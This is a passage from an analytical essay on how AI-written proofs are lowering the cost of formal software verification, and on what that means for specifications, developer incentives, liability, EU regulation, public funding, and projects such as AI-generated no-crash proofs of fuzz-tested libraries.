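But a failed proof reveals only some kinds of mistake. It can show that a specification requires something the program doesn't do, but if the specification requires too little, the proof succeeds and nobody gets a warning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that appears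 more than once. Lahiri's two-line specification for the second meaning requires that every number in the result appear exactly once in the original list, and that every number that appears exactly once in the original be in the result.

That settles which meaning the user intended, but it also allows the result [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. A program that returned this list would satisfy both lines, and a proof that it did would be valid.

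Cheap proofs can also help developers test the specification before anyone verifies the code. A developer could ask a model to prove that any list satisfying Lahiri's two lines is free of duplicates. The attempt would fail, because [1, 1, 3, 4] satisfies both lines and contains a duplicate. Hall recommended something similar in 1990. His team worked out consequences of its specification, such as "no version stored on the project machine is ever changed", and could present them to the client in plain language. The team did not prove these consequences formally, but a model might now prove dozens in an afternoon.

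Somebody still has to think of the questions and judge the answers. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person has to check only the short, readable end of the argument while software checks the long, mechanical end. That is plausible for a cipher, but less so for a large system, where the readable end can also be long. Dodds estimates that definitions made up more than 60% of the code in his AI-assisted project, though his line counts suggest closer to half. He thought that auditing them all would be arduous, and that most projects would have no small core of obviously correct definitions to check instead. He also admits that he has never read seL4's formal model in detail, and guesses that most people who use the kernel haven't either.

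## The case that rules or public money are needed even when proofs are cheap

The dispute about specifications is about how far the price of verification can fall. A separate argument is that even a low price may not be enough, because developers compare it with their own losses, while most of the harm from bugs falls on other people. If so, verification will stay rarer than it should be unless governments require it, pay for it, or make developers liable for the harm.

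### Who bears the harm

Kleppmann mentions this externality only in passing. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes it at length for software security in general. The Commission wrote the report to support a law it was proposing, so it had a reason to look for a market failure, but the mechanisms it describes are plausible.

Users pay for insurance and security monitoring, and after an attack they pay to recover their data. The manufacturer may lose some reputation, but it seldom loses many customers, because replacing a product that a business depends on is expensive and markets such as desktop operating systems offer few alternatives. Some of the losses fall on people who never used the product, such as the owner of a website that attackers flood with traffic from thousands of badly secured devices.

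The Commission argues that customers usually can't recognise secure software, so their losses don't lead them to pay more for it. They see a product's price and features but not the quality of its code, so careful manufacturers earn nothing extra and careless ones undercut them. Manufacturers also gain by being first, because in many software markets the product that attracts the most users early on keeps them. The Commission cites an estimate that better security adds at least 19% to development costs. Manufacturers who won't pay that for ordinary security work may not pay for proofs either, even if they cost a small fraction of what seL4's did.

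Cheap proofs could ease the information problem, because a buyer who distrusts a vendor's claims can run a proof checker or hire somebody to do it. But the buyer also has to understand what the proof covers, and Galois' page of caveats for Amazon's cryptographic library suggests that few buyers would. Better information also doesn't help the owner of the flooded website, because other people chose the devices that flooded it.

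### One product at three prices

Suppose verifying a product would prevent losses of 500, with 50 falling on the developer and 450 on everyone else. The full price of verification, including specification and upkeep, falls from 2,000 to 200 and then to 20.

| Price | Society's net gain from verification | Developer's net gain | Does the developer verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1,500 | −1,950 | No |
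| 200 | 300 | −150 | No |
| 20 | 480 | 30 | Yes |

A falling price can create a case for intervention and later remove it. Suppose verifying a program is worth 500 in total, of which the developer gets 50. If verification costs 2,000, nobody should buy it, and a law requiring it would waste 1,500. At 200, it is worth more than it costs, but the developer would lose 150 and so declines. At 20, the developer buys it without a rule or subsidy.

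The case for rules or public money also gets stronger as the price falls toward the point where the developer will buy. If the developer declines at a price of 499, society loses only 1, but at 51 it loses 449. At 49 the developer buys, and society no longer bears that loss.

The gap lasts longer when the developer bears a smaller share of the harm. If the price halves every year, it falls from 500 to 50 in a little over three years. For a developer who bears only 5 of the 500, the gap lasts almost seven years. The gap never closes if specification and upkeep alone cost more than the developer saves.

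### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most far-reaching proposal in *Provably safe systems*, an early statement of what researchers now call guaranteed safe AI. They want to keep AI systems that are more capable than people under human control. Their proposal relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. A chip would run a program only after checking that it comes with a valid proof. The law would require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to build this check into its products.

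Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug. Society would agree on the safety standards, but enforcement would be automatic. Developers would comply because the hardware physically can't run code that fails the standards, whereas ordinary laws rely on fear of punishment. The controls would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then extend to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips. DNA synthesis machines and drones would need similar controls.

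Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on cheap proofs to make a mandate possible. They describe seL4 as the product of "gargantuan effort" and say that AI would have to build verified systems rapidly and at scale. They also think humanity should accept large expense if necessary, because they see human survival as at stake. That reasoning is much less persuasive for photo-editing software than for a biohazard laboratory.

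Their technical argument for requiring proof is that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough attacker may find it. But a chip can only check whether a valid proof came with the program, so it would also refuse to run safe programs whose proofs nobody has found yet, which at first would include nearly all existing software. The hardware must also resist tampering. They suggest, among other things, that devices erase their keys or disable themselves when they detect an attack, but admit that attackers could exploit this to shut devices down.

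### Making developers liable

If courts held the developer in the example liable for all the harm its bugs cause, its own losses would rise from 50 to 500, and it would pay 200 for verification.

In practice, victims would recover only part of their losses. A customer may have accepted a contract that limits claims, and the website's owner may never find out which devices took part in the attack. If victims recovered 30% of the 450, the developer's expected loss would be 185, so it still wouldn't buy verification at a price of 200. It would buy only if they recovered more than a third. At a price of 100, a little over 11% would be enough. When verification is cheaper, a weaker liability rule is therefore enough to make the developer buy it.

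Liability also lets the developer choose thorough testing, or rewriting the program in a safer language, if that prevents the same harm for less than a proof would cost. But the threat of damages has little effect on a company that can't pay them. The EU moved towards stronger liability in 2024, when it replaced its 1985 directive on defective products with one that covers software.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

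The Commission's 2022 proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. In an assessment for the think tank cep, also titled *Cyber Resilience Act*, Kotovskaia and Eckhardt agree that manufacturers have the wrong incentives and buyers too little information, and they expect the law to make a tangible difference. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), the first reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

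The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, which falls far short of requiring proof. Products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", with secure default settings and a way to receive security updates. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Breaching these requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

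This part of the Act covers only known flaws, so a manufacturer can comply even if its product has many undiscovered ones. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory rules out all errors of that kind, including those nobody has found yet. Complying with the Act may take more work as AI models find more flaws, which would make proofs more attractive by comparison.

The evidence that manufacturers must keep is also conventional, and includes a risk assessment, a design description and test reports. Under the simplest procedure, a manufacturer declares on its own responsibility that the product complies. Under a stricter one, an independent body examines the documents and samples of critical parts, and runs tests or has others run them. A manufacturer could add a machine-checked proof to its file, but the requirements are technology-neutral by design and do not require one.

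The Act also prevents member states from adding their own security requirements for selling a product, in matters the Act covers, so a national law that allowed only verified software on the market would probably conflict with it. Buyers, however, can set stricter requirements for their own purchases. A health ministry, for example, could buy only devices with verified network software. Developers would then have a commercial reason to verify, and the ministry would not need to show that every other product should meet the same standard.

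### Paying for proofs with public money

Rules and liability are hard to apply to open-source software, because there may be no company to fine or sue. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to open-source products that their makers don't monetise. Yet companies build such software into products that millions of people use.

Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same free library, and that verifying it would save each of them $1. Together they would save $1,000, so verification is worthwhile at a price of $200. But no company will pay $200 to save $1, or even $20, and each would prefer that another company paid. Unless the companies cooperate, none has a financial reason to pay for verification until the price falls below $1 or one company is large enough to save more than the whole price by itself.

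*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a post about barriers to verification, makes this point about open-source software such as OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. It argues that AI only partly solves the problem of who pays. It suggests that funders support verification of small, widely used programs, with a concrete plan for getting people to use the result.

One of its candidates is libcurl, a 149,000-line library that transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices. If proof effort grows with the square of code size, as the post assumes in extrapolating from seL4, verifying all of libcurl by hand would take about 4,400 person-years. If AI made the work a thousand times cheaper, it would still cost as much as more than four person-years of labor. The estimate is rough, but volunteers may be unable to pay for verification even after a drastic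 fall in price.

In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, the public funding agency ARIA planned to give three to six teams roughly £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify security-critical software with AI. By October it was funding eight projects. One is Keystone, in which Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are verifying the software that serves language models to users.

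ARIA favours components that protect many other systems, where private demand is likely to fall furthest short of the public benefit. It estimates that a robust defence against attacks on code would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. This is the share it attributes to such attacks out of the total cost of cyberattacks, which it puts at several trillion. The benefit would be that large only if the defence stopped all of these attacks and everybody installed it, so the estimate is an upper limit more than a forecast. But the call costs only £20 million, which the funded work would repay by preventing one fifty-thousandth of a trillion pounds of damage.

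The grant terms also address some of the problems of specification. Each project runs in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for a week, and then the team reviews the results and chooses its next target. ARIA included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use. Operators of critical infrastructure advise on what the specifications should cover. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can inspect them. If a team has taken no steps to deploy or commercialise its software within a year of the project's end, ARIA can require it to release the code or can transfer the commercial rights.

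The projects funded by the call finish by the end of November 2027, and somebody else will then have to pay to keep the proofs valid as the software changes. The call has since reopened for rolling applications to ARIA, but the agency expects to fund only a few more projects.

### What falling prices do to mandates

Opponents of a mandate can argue that cheap proofs make it unnecessary because developers will buy them anyway, while supporters can reply that they make it affordable. Both effects are real, and both occur when a law covers different kinds of products.

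In an example with three products, verifying product A would save its developer 50 and society as a whole 500, as before. The figures are 5 and 100 for product B, and 1 and 10 for product C. The last column below shows how much society gains or loses if a law requires verification of all three, compared with leaving the decision to the developers.

| Price per product | Verified voluntarily | Net effect of the mandate |
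|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None | −5,390 |
| 200 | None | +10 |
| 20 | A | +70 |
| 2 | A and B | +8 |

When verification costs 200, the mandate barely breaks even, because society gains 300 from verifying A but loses 100 on B and 190 on C. At a cost of 20, A needs no mandate, and the mandate gains 80 by covering B and loses only 10 on C. Cheaper verification therefore reduces the damage from applying one rule to products that don't need it. At a cost of 2, the mandate still does a little good, but perhaps less than it costs to run.

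The figures are invented, but they suggest a broad mandate is most useful at intermediate prices. A narrower mandate could make sense earlier. The Cyber Resilience Act already lists browsers, operating systems, password managers and firewalls among the products that can face stricter assessment, and limiting a proof requirement to a list like that would avoid much of the waste on products like C. Enforcement could also be cheap, because a regulator can run a proof checker instead of doing some of the inspection that conventional evidence needs.

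Timing is a more serious difficulty. The Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, but its main requirements won't apply until more than five years later, and the first full review isn't due until December 2030. Donaldson dates the step change in AI-written proofs to late 2025, so a law that had specified proof methods in 2022 could have been out of date before it applied. If the price of verification halves every year, product A's gap opens and closes in less time than the Act needs to go from proposal to full application.

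A mandate could also lock a bad specification into law. The seL4 team changed its abstract specification about 300 times while working on the proofs. If a statute had required the first version, the team would have had to prove that its kernel met requirements it knew to be wrong. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting the details in technical standards that are easier to revise. Tegmark and Omohundro propose rules for changing the rules, such as a formal voting procedure for updating what the hardware enforces. Neither method helps much if the people revising the specification don't notice its errors.

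### Whether a rule can compel a good specification

A law that required developers to verify their software, without specifying which properties to prove, would be easy to satisfy. The developer of the program that finds the largest number in a list could delete both `ensures` lines and prove only that the program stops and never reads past the end of the list. That proof would be valid even if the program always returned the first number. A developer who sees the law as a burden has an incentive to choose the weakest specification that qualifies, and AI could make the proof almost free. Society would then get little of the benefit that justified the law.

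To prevent this, a law or standard has to state what developers must prove. That is feasible for universal properties and for software that implements a public standard. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, though that figure probably applies best to code in languages such as C and C++. A rule against memory errors could accept code written in a memory-safe language in place of a separate proof.

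Even requirements that sound simple can need many decisions. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but someone still has to define "valid". One of ARIA's example projects is a verified controller that decides which devices on a private network may connect to which others. Its specification has to cover how devices join, who approves them, how their keys change, and what happens when somebody withdraws a device's access. Even then, the proof assumes that whoever issues the identities gives them to the right people.

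For requirements particular to one product, a regulator would have to know the business as well as the developer does. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing, but someone still has to decide what the product should do. A regulator could require developers to publish their specifications, as ARIA does, and could pay independent experts to attack the software. Both measures would expose weak specifications but can't guarantee good ones.

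Liability gives developers a more direct reason to get the specification right, because it depends on the harm done, not on whether a proof exists. If a payment program provably meets its specification and still sends money to the wrong people, the developer has to pay. This incentive would weaken if lawmakers accepted any valid proof as a defence, because developers would again gain by proving as little as possible.

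## How far the price of a proof has fallen

Whether developers will buy proofs voluntarily depends on what a proof costs, which has been changing quickly. In 2024, research systems that used language models could verify little beyond short programs with a single loop. In September 2025, Galois found that an AI agent could complete many steps of a difficult proof but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs, written by the company's model Claude, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

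Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification start-up. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Theorem aims its tools at engineers who need guarantees before they merge a change. Both companies gain if people believe that AI has made proofs cheap, which is a reason to be cautious about their cost estimates, though not about the checked proofs.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

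The project started from tests that already existed. Fuzzing means testing a program with very large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. A library can't run by itself, so somebody writes a small program that takes the fuzzer's input and hands it to the library. For an imaginary library that reads and prints the data format JSON, it might look like this:

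```
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  json *tree = json_parse(data, size);
  if (tree != NULL) {
    json_print(tree);
    json_free(tree);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The test contains no expected answer. The fuzzer calls the function over and over with different bytes and watches for a crash. But the test already settles most of what a specification has to settle, namely which code runs, where its input comes from and what counts as a failure. Turning it into a theorem takes roughly these steps:

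1. Compile the test, the library and everything else they call into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. Take a formal model of the processor and of Linux. It defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory, and what happens when the program asks the operating system for something.
3. Replace the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try with every input under 64 MB.
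4. Replace "the fuzzer saw no failure" with "the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion".
5. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and have Rocq's proof checker accept or reject it.

The result is a statement of this form:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program, running in the modelled environment, exits normally.*

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even a fuzzer that has run for years has tried a negligible share of them.

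EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such statements for 239 tests in a few weeks. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the finished proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq and that the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions takes about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

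This method avoids most of the work of writing specifications. Someone had to get the conversion from test to theorem right, but only once, and without asking the maintainers of 123 libraries what their software was for. Theorem called this a "task-level specification generator" in an earlier project, *lf-lean*. People review the rule that produces the specifications, and software applies it to each new case. It works here because never crashing is a universal property.

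If some input crashes the program, the statement is false and cannot be proved. Claude ran into this often. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In those cases the theorem applies to the patched program, not the version already in use.

### What the theorems leave out

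Each theorem covers one compiled program, under the conditions in the model. The program runs in a single thread, so the theorems don't cover bugs that appear only when two threads access the same data at once. It has a fixed amount of memory and is *statically linked*, meaning it carries its own copy of every library it uses, whereas most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start. The model represents Linux only by a description of how it should behave, and the theorems assume that the hardware works correctly.

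A theorem also covers only the functions its test calls. If the JSON library had a function for merging two files, the test above would not call it, and the theorem would hold even if that function were badly written. Nor does the theorem guarantee anything about an application that calls the same functions in a different order.

The choice of processor matters because most servers and laptops don't use RISC-V. A company that runs libexpat on an ordinary server is running different machine code, compiled separately from the same source. If the source relies on behavior that C leaves undefined, the two versions can behave differently. The proof is still good evidence about the source, but it doesn't cover the machine code the company runs.

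This limit may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip's team believes it is the first such proof made public. The price per program was probably higher, because x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V and human experts guided the AI models. Much of that work goes into a framework that later proofs can reuse.

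The count of 239 theorems also leaves out failed attempts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. A fair price per proof would include the computing cost of the failures.

### Why seL4 is a poor yardstick

Anthropic contrasts its results with the years of expert effort that verification used to take. The obvious comparison is seL4, whose proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Claude's 180 million lines are as long as 900 seL4 proofs, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's pace. Claude took a few weeks, so the price of a proof seems to have fallen almost to nothing.

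But the two projects proved different things. The seL4 theorem establishes that the kernel does only what its specification allows, while Claude's theorems mostly show that a program doesn't crash. A JSON library that ignored its input and reported every file as empty would satisfy a theorem of the second kind.

A proof that code won't crash is still worth having. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022), an account of verification work from before AI could do much of it, explains that proofs that code won't crash and proofs that it computes the right result guard against different attacks. The no-crash theorems guard against memory errors, which in a cryptographic module may let an attacker write to memory and run code on the machine. They do almost nothing to rule out errors in what the module computes, which may let an attacker read or forge messages.

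More fuzz tests of the same kind can't close the gap either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) observes that bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should work seldom cause the failures that automated tools detect. A theorem that rules out only those failures would therefore miss most of these bugs too. Developers can narrow the gap by adding assertions to their tests. For example, the JSON test could parse its own printed output and assert that the result matches the original tree, and the theorem would then cover that as well. But the proof would probably cost more, and someone would have to think of the assertion.

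Line counts also mislead because proofs about machine code track registers and memory addresses one instruction at a time, which takes far more text than an argument about a program's data structures. Much of that text is repetitive, and a person writing such a proof by hand would build tools to avoid writing most of it.

In one respect, though, Claude's theorems are stronger than the original seL4 proof. They cover the compiled program, whereas the seL4 proof covered the C code and so depended on the compiler being correct. And proving only that a program never crashes isn't trivial, because showing that a kernel never follows a bad pointer requires many of the same invariants as proving full correctness. Nobody knows how much of the 20 person-years a no-crash proof of seL4 would have taken, so I would not trust any single multiple between the two projects.

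The project also produced two results that relate more directly to the old kind of verification, since both concern what a program computes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The two agreed 99.95% of the time, and all the differences were known edge cases. Both results had an existing reference to work from, a public standard for zlib and a working interpreter for Python.

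### OpenSSL and the Nix collection

According to press reports, Theorem estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost about $220,000, and that verifying 95% of the machine code in the Nix package collection, a very large public store of software, would cost about $134 million. Both figures presumably refer to no-crash theorems. They deserve less weight than the proofs because they are a vendor's estimates, not records of money spent.

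Theorem's figure for OpenSSL can be compared with a project from before AI. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a collection of verified cryptographic routines with 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly, which took roughly three person-years. If a person-year costs $250,000, that is $750,000, a little over three times Theorem's figure. This comparison understates the fall in price because OpenSSL is a much larger program, but it also overstates the fall because EverCrypt's proofs cover correctness and security as well as memory errors.

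EverCrypt also shows how hard it is to say how much work proofs took before AI. Its developers produced about 13,700 lines of verified code per person-year, while the seL4 team produced about 435. Theorem puts the median for landmark projects at roughly 2,558. A fall in price measured from seL4 therefore looks about thirty times as large as one measured from EverCrypt. Part of the gap in productivity comes from the code, since cryptographic routines share much less state than the parts of a kernel do.

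The Nix figure is more ambitious, and its credibility depends on the trend behind it. The same press reports give a doubling time of about two months. Read as a price trend, this means that the price of a given proof halves every two months. The reports also give a saving of about 40% from one model to the next. That saving alone could not sustain the trend, because it would take a new model with the same saving about every six weeks.

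The rest must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from reusing proofs. Statically linked programs carry copies of the same basic routines, such as those for copying memory or comparing text, so a proof about one routine can be used for many programs. This saving is limited to shared routines, and the code unique to each program still needs its own proofs.

Suppose the $134 million depends on the trend continuing for one more year. The price halves every two months on that trend, or six times a year, so the price today would be 2⁶ = 64 times higher, or about $8.6 billion. The table starts from that figure and shows what happens if progress is slower.

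| Price halves every | Price after one year | Time until the price reaches $134 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $134 million | 1 year |
| 3 months | $540 million | 1.5 years |
| 4 months | $1.1 billion | 2 years |
| 6 months | $2.1 billion | 3 years |
| 12 months | $4.3 billion | 6 years |

Even a modest slowdown greatly raises the projected price. If the price halves every four months, which is still very fast by the standards of almost any industry, the job costs eight times as much on the promised date. The delay is less alarming, because the time needed to reach the promised price grows only in proportion to the halving time, whatever the starting price, so a trend half as fast takes twice as long.

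The effect of slower progress also depends on the assumption that prices have a year to fall. If they have only six months, a six-month halving time raises the estimate to about $540 million, four times the original figure instead of sixteen. If the estimate uses today's prices, slower progress doesn't raise it at all. The estimate could also be too high, since forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious.

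Even the optimistic figure leaves out the last 5% of the code. If the cost of a proof grows with the square of a program's size, as it seems to have done in some older projects, the largest and most tangled programs could cost more than their share of the code suggests. These probably include web browsers, which are also among attackers' most sought-after targets. Still, proving even the weaker property for most of a large software collection for around $134 million would be remarkable, since that sum would have paid for fewer than 40 kernels like seL4, at its price of just under $400 a line.

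### Expert time saved on stronger properties

In two projects, experts compared the time they spent on a stronger kind of proof with their estimate of the time it would have taken without AI. They spent about 350 times less time in one project and about four times less in the other.

The larger number comes from Theorem's earlier project. *Logical Foundations* is a textbook on programming and proof, written in Rocq. Theorem had AI translate the book's 1,276 statements into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. Theorem counts two statements as equivalent only if their parts match. Under the simplest definition, any two true statements are equivalent, so the trivial statement "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct".

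AI models translated and proved 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 years.

That ratio counts only the 15 hours, not the computing or the time Theorem spent building the system that generated and graded the specifications. The 2.75 years is Theorem's own estimate, for a job that nobody would have done by hand. The textbook also suits the method. When a model tried to handle a statement together with everything it depended on, each additional dependency cut the success rate to about a third, and the models never succeeded with more than nine. Theorem fixed this by treating each finished piece as settled and giving the model only the next one. Unlike the seL4 kernel,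 a textbook that builds up its ideas in order divides easily into such pieces.

The smaller number comes from a project closer to ordinary verification research. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for contracts that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data, such as by changing a value while another part of the program still relies on it. The proof has to show that the programs the checker accepts are safe, which requires an argument about every construct in the language.

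Lean's developers reported in June 2026 that the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That is about 105 to 126 working days, so by this estimate AI reduced the time by a factor of four or a little more. Claude repaired broken proofs, applied patterns from one case to the next and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. Reasoning about function calls, where a proof has to follow references from one function into another, took two days.

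I find Sergey's result the more informative of the two about what an expert gained at the time, because it includes the thinking that AI could not yet do. But the result is old by now, since Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and later models have done much larger jobs. If they can supply the new ideas too, the ratio should rise sharply, because the work that still needed Sergey limited it.

A more recent project, *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), gives an idea of how big the job is for a large program. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function. By November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines, about three times the length of the seL4 proof, and had finished 4,071 functions, or 16%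 of the program. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

At the same rate, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines, but the agents may have done the easier parts first, since they had covered 35% of the built-in types and only 10% of the interpreter's core. The theorems are also about the Lean copies, and only testing connects those copies to the C code that people run. The project therefore avoids some of the work that Anthropic and Theorem did to reason about compiled programs.

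### What large mathematical proofs cost

The most striking figures come from mathematics. Cook starts from an old rule of thumb that turning one page of an undergraduate textbook into a machine-checked proof takes 40 hours, and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would have needed 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI checked it in Lean in 17 hours. Cook calls this a fall in cost of four orders of magnitude.

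The factor of about 7,800 comes from dividing hours of human work by hours on a clock. Those 17 hours of computing cost money, and a company can shorten the wait by running more agents at once. The factor of 20 is also a guess. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) used case studies to argue, before most of the recent progress, that authors can often afford to have their theorems checked, which suggests that the old price was not always prohibitive.

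A project with a cost estimate provides a better test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one by the AI safety start-up Resolution. The company formalized *resolution of singularities*, a theorem that lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crosses itself with a smooth one. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, broken into small steps, and then left an agent in charge of carrying it out. The job took about a week, produced about 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $135,000 in computing.

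At Cook's rate of 40 hours a page, the 112 pages of that plan would take a person 4,480 hours to formalize, or $448,000 at $100 an hour. That would make AI a little over three times cheaper. Cook's extra factor of 20 would raise the human price to about $9 million and make AI 66 times cheaper. The lower figure may be more accurate, because a plan already broken into small steps should be easier to formalize than a research paper. Either way, the saving in dollars is far smaller than four orders of magnitude.

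The agents read about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), 90% of which they had read before. They wrote about 300 million, or 500 for each line of the finished proof. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen, so most of what the agents wrote was planning, checking or failed attempts. Better models can reduce this waste, which is a reason to expect the price of a proof to keep falling even if the charge per token does not.

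Other projects have used very different amounts of time and computing. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, or more than a million lines a day. At Resolution's price per line, that would have cost about $3 million, though prices per line surely vary. At the other extreme, *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using a personal Claude subscription to formalize a recent paper in financial mathematics, which took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle. Traytel, who develops tools for Isabelle, admits to being "quite clueless" about the paper's subject and mostly encouraged Claude to keep going.

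Any software company could afford a subscription and provide Traytel's level of supervision. But mathematics is a favourable case, because the statement to be proved and a proof that people believe are already in print. Theorem adds that software differs from mathematics in ways that matter to a prover, because the parts of a program are less cleanly separated and more dependent on one another, and the proofs rely more on working through large numbers of cases.

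### Verification burden

All these comparisons set proofs written with AI against proofs written without it. Another comparison, between the cost of proving a program and the cost of writing it, may matter more as AI takes over both jobs. *please measure verification burden*, a post by a proof engineer on the forum LessWrong, calls the ratio between them the *verification burden*:

*verification burden = cost of the proof ÷ cost of writing the program with minimal testing*

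If an AI agent uses 100 tokens to write a program that meets a specification and 1,000 to prove that it does, the burden is 10, the ratio of the second to the first. The post recommends that researchers publish the burden along with the model, the tools and the spread between tasks. It offers a hunch that the burden varies by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in the same field, and by 10 to 100 between fields. Counting agents' tokens makes the burden easier to measure than it used to be, because two agents running the same model are far more alike than two human experts.

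For seL4, the post gives a burden of 5, from 20 person-years of proof and about 4 of implementation. The seL4 team's accounts list only 2.2 person-years for design and coding, which raises the burden to 9. Excluding the work on tools that later projects could reuse brings it back to 5, and the team's forecast for a second kernel implies about 3. This fits the post's prediction that a team working in a narrow field can always lower the burden by first investing in tools made for that field. For Theorem's textbook, the company estimates that humans would need three months to translate it and two and a half years to prove it, a burden of 10.

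None of this measures the burden when AI writes both the code and the proofs. The Anthropic and Theorem project can't measure it either, since people wrote most of those libraries over many years and Claude only proved things about them.

The price of a proof can fall sharply while the burden stays the same. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and $50,000 to prove, and AI then makes both 100 times cheaper. The program now costs $100 and the proof $500, so the proof still costs 5 times as much as the program and the burden is still 5. For a developer with one product to protect, $500 is easy to justify, because a bug would do as much harm as before. But a developer who uses the savings to write 100 times as much code, and wants to prove all of it, would still pay $50,000 for the proofs.

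## Whether AI can write the specification as well

The largest batch of AI-written proofs about software needed hardly any new specifications, because the proofs reused fuzz tests and showed only that programs don't crash. To prove that a program does its particular job, somebody has to state what that job is. If AI could write such specifications reliably, their cost might fall as sharply as the cost of proofs has.

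A recent project shows how much of this work AI can already do. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions.

### How people and AI shared the work on Signal

The proofs are about libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. Among other things, they establish *forward secrecy*, which keeps old messages safe if an attacker later steals a key, and *post-compromise security*, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. A proof that the code never crashes would not establish either property.

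These properties take some care to state. For forward secrecy, somebody has to decide which messages the attacker can see, which keys they can steal, and when. If the attacker in the specification could never steal a key, the theorem would not cover stolen keys, but the checker would still accept its proof.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how the system divides the work:

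1. An agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean.
2. A formal model of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors, defines what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of agents writes the proofs on its own.
4. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it proves the specification that people approved.

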